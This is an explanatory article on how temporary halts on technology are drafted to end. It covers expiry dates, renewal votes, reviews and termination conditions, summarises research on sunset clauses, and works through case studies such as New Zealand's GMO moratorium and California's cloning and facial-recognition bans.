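# Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews in temporary halts on technology

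## How a temporary halt can be written to end

A halt is a prohibition, presented as temporary, on developing or using a technology. Governments, treaty bodies and companies sometimes impose one until they know more about the technology or have written rules for it. Lawyers call this a moratorium, which USLegal's *Moratorium Law and Legal Definition* describes as suspending an activity until a future event. Drafters have four main devices for ending a halt: an expiry date, a renewal vote, a scheduled review of the evidence, and a condition that must hold before the halt ends. An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends the halt on a set day unless someone acts to extend it. The four devices differ most when nobody acts, which is common in legislatures.

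### One halt, four versions

A parliament with two houses could pass a law that says only "No one may release product X," which takes effect on 1 January 2030 and is enforced by an agency. Legislation ordinarily stays in force until later legislation repeals it (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022, *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*), so this law would ban product X indefinitely, even if ministers had called the measure temporary in debate. To make the ban temporary, the law would need a second sentence providing for its end.

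If that sentence is an expiry date, such as "This Act ceases to have effect on 31 December 2034", the halt ends without anyone having to act. Those who want it to continue must get a new law through every stage before that date. Molloy and colleagues treat exactly what expires as the first thing a clause has to settle. They contrast Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020, which expired as a whole, with a Scottish act of the same year, in which only the first part expired. If the law on product X also requires firms to report their experiments, an expiry date on the whole act ends that requirement on the same day as the halt.

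A renewal clause sets a shorter term and lets legislators vote to extend it: "This Act ceases to have effect on 31 December 2031, and on each 31 December after that, unless both Houses have resolved during the year to continue it." This vote is called a reauthorization. Under a similar clause in Canada's Anti-Terrorism Act of 2001, certain powers would cease to apply at the end of the fifteenth sitting day of Parliament after 31 December 2006 unless both Houses passed a resolution extending them. Molloy and colleagues fairly complain that an ordinary reader could hardly work out which day that was. If legislators do nothing, the halt ends, as it does under a bare expiry date, but continuing it is much easier because they need only a yes-or-no vote on a prepared text instead of a new bill.

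The third version replaces the end date with a scheduled review: "The agency must examine the evidence on product X and report to Parliament by 31 December 2032." A scheduled review is a duty to examine the evidence by a set date, and does not by itself end or extend a halt. The British government's *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013) distinguishes a sunset provision, which makes legislation cease to have effect at some point, from a review provision, which requires a person to assess how effective the legislation has been. University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*, however, counts a clause that automatically triggers a review as a form of sunset clause, so the text of a halt is a better guide to its effect than its label. If the agency never reports, it has broken a legal duty, but product X stays off the market. The product also stays off the market if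 the agency reports that it is harmless and Parliament does not act.

The last version has a termination condition, which must be met before the halt ends, instead of an end date: "This Act ceases to have effect when the agency finds that product X will not cause harm Y." The halt continues until developers produce evidence and the agency accepts it.

| Version of the halt | Who must act | By when | Default: what happens if nobody acts |
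|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Parliament, by passing a new law if it wants the halt to continue | 31 December 2034 | The halt ends |
| Renewal vote | Both Houses, by resolution, if they want the halt to continue | 31 December of each year from 2031 | The halt ends |
| Scheduled review | The agency, by reporting; then Parliament, if it wants to change anything | 31 December 2032 for the report; no date for Parliament | The halt continues |
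| Termination condition | Developers, by bringing evidence; the agency, by making the finding | No date | The halt continues |

### The default

The default is what happens to the halt if the responsible body does nothing. Suppose that in 2034 one House thinks product X dangerous, the other thinks it fine, and neither will give way. Under the expiry date, the product can go on sale on 1 January 2035. Under the termination condition, it cannot if the agency is as undecided as the parliament, even though the evidence and opinions are the same. With an expiry date or a renewal vote, either House can end the halt by withholding its consent, whereas with a review or a condition, either House can preserve it by refusing to repeal. Ruhl and Salzman (2015) make the same observation about sunset dates in *Regulatory Exit*, a study of how governments withdraw from regulation, noting that those who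 want to block the exit must act to stop it. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen built much of his theory of temporary legislation on this shift in the burden of lawmaking.

Drafters can also hide the default inside a procedure. British ministers often extend a law by order. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses of Parliament must approve the order. Under the negative procedure, it becomes law after a set period unless one House objects. A halt that ministers could extend by the negative procedure would therefore continue if a minister made the order and neither House objected. Drafters could accurately describe either arrangement as "subject to parliamentary renewal".

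A halt lapses when nobody renews it. To lift a halt, somebody must decide that product X may go on sale and answer for that decision. A lapse leaves no finding behind, so a reader of the statute book in 2036 could not tell whether Parliament had concluded that product X was safe, had failed to agree, or had run out of time. Colorado's system for reviewing its regulators allows for this ambiguity. *The Sunset Process*, by the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services, explains that the legislature must pass a bill to keep an agency that is due to terminate, and that a committee that wants the agency gone may just decline to introduce one. The agency then gets a year to wind up its affairs. The committee has held a public hearing and made a decision, but no legislation records it.

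Colorado is also where the modern sunset clause began. Time-limited statutes are centuries older, but the state passed the first general sunset law in 1976, from a draft by members of the citizens' group Common Cause. Stephens (1982), in *The Status of Sunset in the States*, counted 35 states with laws that would automatically terminate agencies unless the legislature recreated them. The Colorado law targeted regulators. Its text, as reproduced in Justia's *2021 Colorado Code* (2021), says they tend to become "unnecessarily restrictive". The modern use of expiry as a default therefore began with a presumption that regulation has to keep justifying itself.

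### Bans, licences and voluntary pauses

While in force, a temporary halt and a permanent ban can forbid the same act with the same penalties. A parliament can repeal a "permanent" ban whenever it likes, so permanence here means only that the law contains no plan for its own end. The distinction still matters politically. Reints (2019) reported in *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing* that 18 scientists had called that year for governments to disallow the clinical editing of human sperm, eggs and embryos for around five years, and had said that they did not want a permanent ban.

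Licensing is harder to separate from a halt. Under a licensing regime, nobody may release a product without permission, but each applicant can earn permission for its own product while the rule stays in place for everyone else. Ruhl and Salzman distinguish "Government Exit", in which the state withdraws from the field, as it does when a halt ends, from "Party Exit", in which one regulated party is freed from a rule that remains. If the termination condition in the example referred to "the applicant's version of product X" instead of "product X", the halt would become a licensing regime. A practical test is whether one developer's evidence frees only that developer or its competitors as well.

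A voluntary pause is not legally binding. A company stops its own work and can start again whenever it chooses. It may publish an expiry date or a condition for resuming, but the company that wants to resume is also the one that decides whether it may. Competitors can carry on in the meantime. A default matters little, because no outside body has to act for the pause to end.

### Hardening

Hardening is the change of a temporary halt into one that is permanent in law or in practice. To make a halt permanent in law, parliament votes to delete the end date, such as "31 December 2034", and keeps the rest. Advocates of a measure may aim for this from the start, since a time limit can help a law pass and then be removed. The US tax cuts of 2001 had an end date in 2010. Molloy and colleagues recount that the cuts' Republican backers attacked the date almost at once, and the House of Representatives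 voted to make the repeal of the estate tax permanent.

A halt can become permanent in practice without such a vote. This happens to a halt with a review clause if nobody reads the reports, and to one with a termination condition if nobody ever meets the condition. Even a halt with an end date can become permanent through routine renewal. Ruhl and Salzman describe something similar in US permits to graze livestock on public land. The permits are supposed to end after ten years, but officials lawfully renew them for the same users, often for decades.

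A hardened halt is not necessarily a mistake. If the reason for stopping product X still holds in 2050, a halt still in force then is doing what it was meant to do. The problem is a halt that outlives its reason. The opposite also happens when officials stop enforcing a law that is still on the books, which Ruhl and Salzman call "De Facto Exit". US federal prosecutors did this with some marijuana offences. A halt on product X could end the same way without any parliament voting to end it.

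### Safety assurance

Some halts exist because a technology still lacks safety assurance, which is evidence strong enough to justify believing that it will not cause the feared harm. Assurance takes more than a clean record. If a product causes a disaster once in every 10,000 uses, a trial of 1,000 uses will show no disaster about nine times in ten, so a clean trial of that size would not prove the product safe. Assurance requires either far more trials or an understanding of the product good enough to explain why the harm will not occur.

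A condition of this kind usually puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction to end. The nearest well-studied parallel is the US Endangered Species Act, under which a species loses its protection once officials judge that it has recovered. Ruhl and Salzman describe this as "proving a negative", since someone must show that the threats behind the original listing no longer exist, and they note that delisting has been rare. They contrast it with conditions that anyone can check, such as the tax credit for hybrid cars, which ran out once a manufacturer had sold 60,000 of them. A halt on product X could use either type of condition. "When 60,000 volunteers have used it for a year without harm Y" is demanding, but everyone can see how far off it is. "When the agency finds it safe" depends on officials' judgment, and an official who fears blame for a premature release has a strong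 reason to wait. Waiting too long, which Ruhl and Salzman call tardy exit, deprives society of the benefits of a safe product, and those losses tend to be much less visible than the harm from a premature release.

Other halts give authorities time to draft rules. Local governments in the United States often freeze building while planners write a new zoning code. In 2002 the Supreme Court upheld a 32-month freeze of this type around Lake Tahoe, in a case that Jordan Kahn analyses. *Land Use Moratoria* reprints a passage in which the opinion allowed that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism". Because the authority can write the code itself, it can estimate how long the writing will take, set the expiry date to match, and use the date as a deadline for its own staff. Once the new code takes effect, the freeze has no further purpose.

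A parliament that is waiting for assurance that product X is safe has no comparable control. It can pay for research and require developers to run tests, but it cannot control what the tests will find or when. The evidence may well emerge by 31 December 2034, but a halt that lapses on that date ends whether or not anyone has learned that the product is safe.

Real proposals often serve both purposes. The scientists who wanted to halt heritable gene editing suggested a fixed period of about five years, after which a country could permit a particular use only if it met certain conditions. Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later* lists these conditions, which include international consultation and broad agreement within the country's own society. The general prohibition would expire automatically, but each use would still need its own justification.

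## Reasons for an end date, and what research on sunset clauses has found

People who want to halt a technology risk seeing the halt lapse if they accept an end date. Defenders of end dates usually offer three reasons for taking that risk. A later legislature will know more than the present one. Opponents will put up with a law that they can contest again in a few years. And when the date arrives, supporters will have to argue for keeping the law, instead of critics having to argue for repealing it.

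Scholars developed and tested these reasons on ordinary statutes and government agencies, such as tax cuts, antiterrorism powers and state licensing boards. None of the statistical work on sunset clauses examined halts on technology. The shift in the burden of renewal applies fully to such halts because it follows from the wording of the clause. The other two reasons depend on how opponents behave and what evidence turns up, and both may differ when a law bans something new.

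### The theory

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, found that the first US Congress was already arguing over whether laws should expire by default. Some members saw no need for an end date in their law on import duties, because a later Congress could always repeal it. Elbridge Gerry answered that the president or a single house could block a repeal. The members adopted James Madison's proposal for an end date.

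Alexander Hamilton defended the constitutional rule that Congress may fund the army for only two years at a time. He argued that legislators would have to reconsider the army regularly and vote in full view of their constituents, and that the opposition would use each vote to rouse the public. Gersen finds this argument plausible but not obviously right. He asks why we should assume that a later legislature would fail to repeal a plainly bad law. He also points out that renewal debates may be more perfunctory than the original debate, in which case a series of temporary laws could keep a bad policy in place.

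Gersen's case for temporary laws rests mainly on information. A law with an end date splits one decision into several, so legislators can use facts that emerge in between. Gersen also worries that a vivid event, such as a terrorist attack, leads people to overestimate a danger and demand more regulation than it warrants. An expiry date lets legislators respond at once and decide again when fear has subsided. He adds that lobbyists have more reason to be honest with legislators whom they will need again. A temporary law does better than a permanent one when the first judgment is likely to be wrong, but worse when it is likely to be right. Gersen thinks first judgments about newly recognised risks are likely to be wrong, so he recommends a presumption in favour of temporary laws for them.

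Arithmetic helps explain the second reason, the appeal to opponents. Gersen writes the value of a law that yields a benefit *v* every year as *v* + δ*v* + δ²*v* and so on, where δ is a number below one that gives later benefits less weight. If the law lasts for ever, the sum is *v*/(1 − δ). With *v* at 1 and δ at 0.9, a permanent law is worth 10 and a five-year law about 4.1. The same sum works for losses, so a company would lose about 41 per cent as much from a five-year halt as from a permanent one.

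That calculation assumes the halt ends after five years. If the company expects legislators to renew it at each expiry with probability *r*, its expected loss becomes 4.1/(1 − 0.59*r*), which is 5.8 for an even chance of renewal and 8.7 for a nine-in-ten chance. An end date is therefore a real concession only to opponents who think the halt might lapse, and supporters who privately regard renewal as a formality give up very little by offering one.

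Gersen also separates the political effort of passing a law from the effort of defending it afterwards. A temporary law probably takes less effort to pass the first time, but its supporters must work to renew it when it expires. Suppose that a permanent halt takes 100 units of effort, that a temporary one takes 70 units each time, and that legislators discount future effort by about 10 per cent a year. If the temporary halt expires after three years, the discounted total for passing it and renewing it once is 121 units. If it expires after ten years, the total is 94.

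The effort needed to defend the law complicates this comparison. Opponents of a three-year law have little reason to campaign for repeal in the second year when they can wait for it to expire. They will at first fight a ten-year law as if it were permanent. Gersen concludes that neither temporary nor permanent laws take less effort in general. Temporary laws more clearly shift work to whoever holds office in the year they expire.

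### Two official proposals on human cloning

Two American advisory bodies applied this reasoning to a technology. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. President Clinton gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, an expert panel, ninety days to advise him on human cloning. In *Cloning Human Beings* (1997) the commission recommended a federal law against creating a child by the method used for Dolly. It insisted on a sunset clause that would make Congress return to the question after three to five years, and it wanted an oversight body to report on the science and ethics before the ban expired.

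The commissioners had agreed that the procedure was, at the time, too dangerous for any child born from it. They had not agreed on the other moral objections, which they thought needed longer public debate. An end date made sense for a ban based on safety, because the danger might lessen as the science improved, and the review would show whether it had. California passed a five-year cloning ban the same year.

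Five years later, in *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), the President's Council on Bioethics, appointed by George W. Bush, unanimously recommended a ban on cloning to produce children, with no end date. Its members split over cloning embryos for medical research. Ten recommended a four-year moratorium, and seven recommended letting it proceed under regulation.

Even the ten did not agree on what the moratorium was for. Some would have preferred a permanent ban, while others wanted more time before deciding. Both groups could support a four-year halt, though they would presumably have disagreed about what to do when it ended in 2006. The ten argued that four years would allow time for a national debate, further animal experiments and work on rules for embryo research as a whole. They also thought that a moratorium showed more regard for medical research than a ban would.

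The seven dissenters argued that waiting would not bring the missing knowledge, because animal experiments could not supply the needed understanding of human disease and only the research itself would show its value. Congress enacted neither body's proposal, so nobody learned what legislators would have done when either halt expired. But the 2002 split shows that an end date can help form a majority without settling what its members expect to happen at the end.

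### Kysar's reply

Much of the case against end dates comes from tax law. An official list of US tax provisions due to expire between 2009 and 2020 had 251 entries, whereas lists from the early 1990s had fewer than twenty each. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, drew on this experience to argue for a presumption against expiry dates. She notes that legislators can still repeal a law without an expiry date, which she calls "lasting" legislation, when they learn something new. Her example is the ban on HIV-positive foreigners entering the United States, which Congress wrote into law in 1993 and removed in 2008, after scientific opinion had changed.

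Congress did correct its mistake without a sunset clause, but it took fifteen years. A five-year sunset would have forced it to vote on the ban at least twice in that time, though it might well have voted to renew it.

Kysar argues more broadly that a deadline does not make anyone use better information. Legislators may make up their minds before the renewal vote, or follow the groups that lobby them hardest. To use an end date well, they would also have to know in advance which laws rest on poor information and when better information will arrive. In theory, a law should expire when it starts to do more harm than good, but its drafters cannot know when that will be. Renewal also wastes effort if the original policy was right.

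The deadline can also distort the evidence. People crowd transactions into the period before a temporary tax cut ends, so economists who measure the response learn little about what a lasting cut would do. A firm may not make costly changes to comply with an environmental rule that it expects to lapse. A developer facing a halt could likewise prepare for the expiry date instead of paying for safety tests.

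Kysar also disputes Gersen's claims about psychology. People do overreact to some new dangers, but she lists biases that push in the opposite direction. People dismiss evidence that contradicts their beliefs, hold on to benefits they already have, and give too much weight to immediate losses compared with later ones. She thinks lawmakers' long struggles to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes fit this pattern. If the public underestimates a danger, an expiry date removes a protection that was already too weak.

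However, her three examples were all products in wide use. A technology that is not yet on sale has fewer users to resent losing it, though it may have investors and patients waiting for a treatment. An end date can correct a bias or add to one, depending on which error people are making about the technology, and neither scholar offers a way to identify that error in advance.

Because a provision can lapse without a vote, the threat of expiry is more credible than the threat of repeal, and Kysar argues that legislators use it to extract campaign contributions and other favours. One member of Congress, asked why a set of temporary tax breaks had not become permanent, replied, "I'd lose all my friends!" A lobbyist said he would warn clients that even a six-month extension was unlikely, then obtain a year and keep the clients. Congress had been renewing its tax credit for research for nearly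 three decades when President Obama proposed making it permanent in his 2011 budget. Senate Republicans wrote to ask for an extension instead.

The incentives are reversed for a halt on technology. Companies that want a tax break need Congress to vote for it every time, while companies that want a halt to end need only prevent a vote. Those who gain from the halt are usually members of the public, each with a small stake, and Kysar notes that such people are hard to organise. Her evidence gives reason to expect heavy lobbying at each deadline. Lobbying keeps temporary tax laws in force, but with a halt the best-funded lobbying would probably be for letting it lapse.

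Kysar's presumption against end dates is weaker for emergencies and experiments, which are close to the cases where Gersen wants a presumption in favour of them. The two therefore disagree less about a new and poorly understood technology than the titles of their papers suggest. They still disagree about whether legislators will do anything useful with the chance to reconsider a law when it expires.

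### Do end dates win over opponents?

Gersen and Kysar argued mostly from theory and history. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested experimentally whether end dates make opponents more accepting. In autumn 2019 they recruited 1,639 American adults through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read about one bill in Congress and rated it on a seven-point scale.

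The bills varied in three ways, which made eighteen versions with about 91 readers each. The topic was either drug overdose deaths or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. The slant was liberal, neutral or conservative. For drugs, the liberal bill legalised supervised drug-use sites, the neutral one trained police and paramedics to respond to overdoses, and the conservative one raised the penalties for possession. For Medicaid, the liberal bill covered more people, including some undocumented migrants, the neutral one gave patients more information, and the conservative one required many recipients to work or volunteer.

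The third difference was the sunset clause. Some readers saw none. Others read that the law would expire in five years unless Congress renewed it, which the researchers called a standard sunset. A final group read that it would expire in five years unless the federal health department certified that it had worked, a conditional sunset. The researchers expected both clauses to increase support, especially among people who disliked the bill's politics, and expected the conditional clause to increase it more.

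Neither clause increased support overall. The standard sunset changed the average rating by −0.003 points and the conditional one by 0.056, each with a standard error of 0.112. The researchers chose a sample large enough to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a four per cent difference, so this null result is fairly informative. Effects appeared when they separated the bills by slant. The table gives the average support among readers of each political leaning.

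| Readers and bill | No sunset | Standard sunset | Conditional sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals reading a conservative bill | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Conservatives reading a liberal bill | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
| Liberals reading a liberal bill | 5.24 | 4.92 | 5.19 |
| Conservatives reading a conservative bill | 4.48 | 4.88 | 5.08 |

Liberals became a little more than half a point more favourable to conservative bills that had either kind of sunset. Conservatives did not become more favourable to liberal bills with sunsets. Underhill and Ayres called this a "sucker" effect, because only one side compromised. The shift was modest even among liberals, whose average stayed below the midpoint of the scale, so they still leaned against the bills.

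The contrast between the two camps is also less certain than the article's title implies. Only about sixty conservatives read each version of the liberal bills. According to the published averages and standard errors, liberals responded to an opposing bill about 0.7 of a point more than conservatives did, but the standard error of that gap is close to 0.5, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The researchers acknowledged that their subgroups were small and that they had not corrected for running many tests.

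They noted other limits. Just over half the sample was liberal and 34 per cent conservative, and 77 per cent had a four-year degree. Both policy goals, fewer overdose deaths and healthier Medicaid patients, appealed more to liberals from the start. The participants were members of the public, who may not reason as legislators do.

Both clauses persuaded readers that Congress was less likely to keep a law that had failed. Conservatives doubted this more than liberals did. When a bill had a sunset, they rated the chance of Congress keeping a failed law at 3.60 out of 7, against 2.93 among liberals. This fits the arithmetic about renewal, since people who expect the law to survive its deadline have little reason to soften their opposition. The researchers also tested whether trust in science, the priority people gave to the policy goal, or living in a state that the other party controlled explained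 the gap, and none of them did.

The experiment is only a rough guide to halts. Its conditional sunset ended a law unless officials made a finding, which is the reverse of a termination condition. Neither clause affected support for neutral bills, which are perhaps the closest match to a halt that does not divide people by party. The strongest opponents of a halt also tend to be companies and researchers with money or careers at stake, and an online survey of the public would reach few of them.

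### Why bills with end dates pass more often

The record of actual legislation looks more favourable. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, studied 1,025 randomly chosen bills from the 110th Congress (2007 to 2009), of which about 31 per cent had some time limit. About 13 per cent of the bills with a time limit became law, compared with 5 per cent of the others.

That gap could arise without any compromise. Sponsors may use end dates mostly on routine bills that would pass anyway. They may also add them to bills in trouble, which would make end dates look less useful than they are. Fagan and Bilgel tried to separate cause from selection with an instrument, meaning something that influences whether a sponsor uses a sunset but has no other connection with whether the bill passes. Their instrument was the number of children the legislator had. They estimated that a sunset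 raises the probability of passage by about 60 per cent, or by about 20 per cent if the bill already contains another one. If the 60 per cent is a proportional increase, a bill with a 5 per cent chance of passing would rise to about 8 per cent.

The estimate depends heavily on the instrument. Legislators with more children may also differ in age, seniority, religion or party, and any of these could affect how their bills fare. If so, the estimated effect of the sunset clause would include some of that influence.

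This study and the experiment could both be right, because an end date can help a bill pass without changing any opponent's mind, as often happens in American budget procedure. The 2017 tax cuts were projected to cost 2.2 trillion dollars over ten years if all of them lasted, and 1.5 trillion with the expiry dates. The lower figure let the bill qualify for a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where it received no Democratic votes. Underhill and Ayres cite it as a case where sunsets made compromise unnecessary.

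Looking less expensive would do little to help a halt on technology pass, since a prohibition normally costs the treasury almost nothing. The higher passage rate of bills with end dates therefore probably overstates how much an end date would help a halt. An end date might still appeal to opponents, but the experiment found that effect only for some readers and some bills. The best direct example may still be the President's Council, where ten members could agree on a four-year halt.

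### State sunset laws

The American states have a longer record with sunset laws, although their laws, which followed Colorado's, apply to agencies and rules. Ryan Quandt's study of these laws covers every year from 1963 to 2022. The Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?* summarises his results. Quandt works at the institute, which campaigns for less government and more transparency in the states.

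Quandt separated three designs that earlier researchers had grouped together: laws that put agencies up for termination, laws that make individual rules expire, and resets that a governor orders. His main method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in income after states adopted a law with the change over the same years in states without one. He estimates that real output per person rose by roughly 27 to 60 per cent over time under laws aimed at agencies.

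For laws aimed at rules, Quandt used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states built to resemble the state in question before it adopted the law. Tennessee, which adopted its law in 1991, ended up about 3,000 dollars per person ahead of its synthetic control. It had the strictest design, in which administrative rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. The gains in New Hampshire and Utah were too uncertain to count, and Idaho's reset was too recent to judge. Quandt interprets the results as a single removal of low-value agencies and rules, which raises output once but does not speed up growth afterwards.

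The larger estimate is hard to believe. For it to be right, reviews of licensing boards and similar bodies would have to make a state between a quarter and three-fifths richer, while in Tennessee, the clearest success, the gain was a few per cent of output. Most states adopted agency sunsets within about six years, so the comparison depends heavily on the minority that did not and on any other differences between the two groups after the 1970s.

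Sunset reviews do not seem to have transformed government agencies either. Underhill and Ayres cite a survey in which Richard Kearney found that twelve states had given up the reviews because they were expensive, attracted heavy lobbying and little public participation, and terminated few agencies. Gersen quotes the judge and scholar Guido Calabresi, who thought the reviews had abolished only trivial regulations.

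*Get in line*, by Brian Baugus, Feler Bose and Jeffry Jacob (2021), examines whether part-time legislatures use the same laws to keep executive agencies in check. This question is closer to what the legislators who wrote the state laws wanted, but it is less relevant to halts, because a halt restrains developers and its deadline is not aimed at the officials who enforce it.

Quandt's most useful finding for halts is that the results of sunset clauses depend on whether the threat of expiry is credible and whether the legislature can carry out real reviews. A legislature without the staff to assess a technology gets the deadline without the information that was supposed to justify it. However, Quandt measured success by output per person, so a clause that works by clearing away rules would score well even if one of those rules had been preventing a rare disaster.

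### What a halt leaves people able to learn

When an ordinary law is passed for a trial period, researchers can study its effects. The bills in the experiment included money for research on whether they worked, and a five-year trial of higher drug penalties would give evaluators five years of overdose figures. During a halt on releasing a product, however, researchers can measure what society loses by going without it, but they cannot observe whether it would have caused the feared harm, because nobody is using it.

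Evidence about safety has to come from elsewhere, such as laboratory work, animal studies, trials exempt from the halt or countries without one. Gersen's argument that a later decision will be better informed therefore holds for a halt only to the extent that such work continues. The two cloning proposals differed on this. The 1997 commission wanted to ban the creation of a child and warned against drafting that would interfere with other research, so scientists could keep cloning animals and learning from the results. The 2002 moratorium would have stopped the research itself for four years.

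## Halts that ended or were replaced when their first term ran out

When a halt ends on its date, any other law that covers the activity applies again. That may be a licensing system under which a regulator can still refuse a dangerous product. If there is no such law, the activity becomes legal immediately. The expiry clause can be worded the same way in both cases. Five halts reached the end of a first term between 2000 and 2023. Case-by-case approval replaced three of them, one ended with no rule in its place, and California replaced the fifth with a permanent ban.

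### New Zealand: a new law ready on the day

New Zealand had allowed the release of genetically modified organisms since 1996, provided that a regulator, the Environmental Risk Management Authority, approved each release. In July 2001, after a 14-month inquiry, a royal commission advised the country to proceed cautiously without ruling the technology out, and made 49 recommendations. The commission had heard more than 400 experts and considered over 10,000 public submissions, according to the Ministry for the Environment's *Genetic Modification* (2003).

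The government accepted the general strategy but wanted to wait longer before any release. In a 2001 speech published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, a minister said there should be no releases until Parliament had changed the 1996 law and researchers had done the work the commission thought necessary. Nobody had found that the organisms were harmful, and the halt was meant to give officials time to write rules and gather evidence.

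For two years, from 29 October 2001 to the close of 29 October 2003, New Zealand's *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms (Genetically Modified Organisms) Amendment Act 2002* stopped the regulatory authority from considering or approving applications to release genetically modified organisms. Because the act took effect only in 2002, Parliament backdated the start and made the authority review certain approvals it had issued in the gap. The act let field tests continue under extra controls, so researchers could still learn from them during the halt, although newspapers often called it a ban on crop trials.

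The government spent more than 7 million New Zealand dollars on research into the effects of modified organisms on health, the environment, the economy and society. It also paid the authority to develop ways to estimate the economic impact of a release. Meanwhile, officials rewrote the law. A Cabinet minute published by the Ministry for the Environment shows that ministers planned to introduce a bill by the end of March 2003 and finish the changes before the halt expired, and noted that the timing was tight.

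According to the New Zealand Parliament's *Biosecurity Amendment Act (No 2) 2003* (2003), the legislature split the bill into separate acts on 9 October. The main act received royal assent on 20 October, nine days before the deadline, and came into force on 30 October, the day after the halt ended. *NZ biotech welcomes govt's GM decision* (O'Neill, 2003), a trade-press report, gives the vote as 92 to 24 and dates it Wednesday 15 October, although the minister's speech moving the third reading is dated 14 October.

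The debate confused the new law with the end of the halt. Jeanette Fitzsimons, co-leader of the Green Party, argued in *Fitzsimmons' Noom Bill 3rd reading speech* that the bill would put the lifting of the halt into operation. The minister said in a speech published in Scoop's *Third reading of the NOOM Bill, Tues Oct 14, 2003* (2003) that the 1996 law already allowed releases and that the new bill only added safeguards. The minister was right on the legal point, because if Parliament had rejected the bill, the halt would still have expired on 29 October and the authority would have gone back to the old rules.

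Fitzsimons had a point politically, though. United Future, a small party whose statement appears in Scoop's *Lifting the GE Moratorium*, supported ending the halt only if the safeguards came first. Without the bill, the government might have come under pressure to pass an extension. The public seems to have wanted one anyway. Fickling (2003) reported in *New Zealand to allow trials of GM crops as two-year ban ends* that two-thirds of residents favoured keeping the halt. It still ended on schedule because expiry was the default.

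From 30 October the authority could again consider releases one at a time. It may approve an organism only if it has enough information, the organism meets minimum standards, and the benefits outweigh the risks. The new law also created conditional release, which lets the authority approve a release with controls attached, as the Office of the Minister for the Environment's *Government Response to the Royal Commission on Genetic Modification* had proposed. The authority can, for instance, require growers to remove plants before they flower, or allow the release of male animals only.

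The New Zealand Parliament's *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Amendment Act 2003* also put time limits on conditional approvals. An approval that does not set an expiry date lapses after five years at the latest, and the organism must then be removed unless the authority has granted another approval. A conditional release therefore ends if the regulator does not act, whereas the halt's expiry made releases possible again unless Parliament intervened.

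### Australia and Switzerland: back to case-by-case approval

Australia's halt concerned xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal cells, tissues or organs into people. Surgeons hoped pigs could make up for the shortage of human donors. But pigs carry retroviruses in their DNA, and nobody knew whether one could infect a patient and spread to others. In December 2004 the National Health and Medical Research Council, the government's medical research funder and adviser, decided that Australia should have no clinical trials for five years.

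Laboratory work continued, and trials in other countries produced evidence from patients. Living Cell Technologies, a company listed in Australia, began implanting insulin-producing pig cells in people with diabetes in Russia in 2007 and in New Zealand in 2009. In 2008, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Changsha, China, agreed on principles for regulating such trials.

When the five years ended in December 2009, the council reviewed the question and decided that trials could go ahead if regulators had a proper system for approving and monitoring them. Anyone proposing a trial would then have to satisfy research ethics committees and the country's medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration. The council concluded that supervised trials had become an acceptable way to find out whether animal transplants were safe. Of the four halts that ended, this is the only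 one where an expert body reconsidered and answered the original safety question before letting people proceed.

Switzerland put its halt on new nuclear plants into the constitution. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, opponents of nuclear power gathered signatures for two popular initiatives, proposals that go directly to voters. On 23 September 1990, 47.1 per cent of voters supported phasing out nuclear power altogether, so that initiative failed. The other, which barred the government for ten years from licensing new plants, passed with 54.5 per cent. The temporary measure drew more support, but it was also less restrictive, since existing reactors could keep running.

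The government spent the decade on a programme called Energy 2000, which aimed to restrain energy use and expand renewable sources. The programme had much more to do with whether the country needed more reactors than with whether new ones would be safe.

The halt ended in September 2000 without any decision to lift it. In 1999 campaigners had submitted signatures for another ten years, but the vote was not held until 18 May 2003, when 58.4 per cent rejected the proposal. By then it would have been a new halt rather than an extension. The defeat was clear enough that the delay probably did not change the outcome. Still, supporters of a halt may have to start the renewal years before it expires, and even then it can lapse before the vote.

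Little changed when the Swiss halt on new nuclear plants lapsed. Companies still needed a general licence from the federal government to build a reactor. A new Nuclear Energy Act, in force from 2005, kept that requirement and let citizens force a referendum on each licence. Companies did not apply for new plants until 2008, and the government suspended their three applications after the Fukushima accident in 2011. In 2017 voters approved a law that banned new plants indefinitely. By contrast, parliament kept renewing Switzerland's halt on growing genetically modified crops.

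### California: one permanent ban and one lapse

California's ban on human cloning, one of the first legislative responses to Dolly the sheep, took effect at the start of 1998 and was due to expire at the start of 2003. It covered attempts to create a child, so laboratory research on cloned embryos could continue. The legislature also asked for an expert panel to study the medical, ethical and social questions and report before the ban was due to expire.

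In January 2002 that panel, the California Advisory Committee on Human Cloning, unanimously recommended that the state permanently ban cloning to produce children and permit cloning for research under regulation. Legislators voted later that year to harden the ban by removing its end date, and a separate act declared embryonic stem-cell research lawful. The committee still thought the procedure dangerous, so the original reason for the ban remained, and legislators had the committee's report when they acted.

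The review had separated a use that almost everyone opposed from one that people disagreed about. The President's Council on Bioethics found the same divide that year. The temporary ban made it easier to reach a decision on the first use without having to reach one on the second.

California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras came with no study, and no law replaced it when it expired. Assembly Bill 1215, which took effect on 1 January 2020, prohibited police from running facial recognition or other biometric surveillance on body cameras or their footage. Its sponsors worried about errors, which they said fell hardest on women, young people and people of colour. They also objected that cameras introduced to hold officers to account would be used to track the public. In a 2019 test, the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of the state's 120 legislators through a commercial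 system, which wrongly matched 26 of them to people in a database of arrest photographs.

The bill originally had no end date, but legislators limited the ban to three years before passing it. The act did not require anyone to measure error rates, report on how police used the technology, or draft standards. Federal scientists published extensive tests of facial recognition systems during those years, but nobody was responsible for telling the legislature what the results meant for body cameras.

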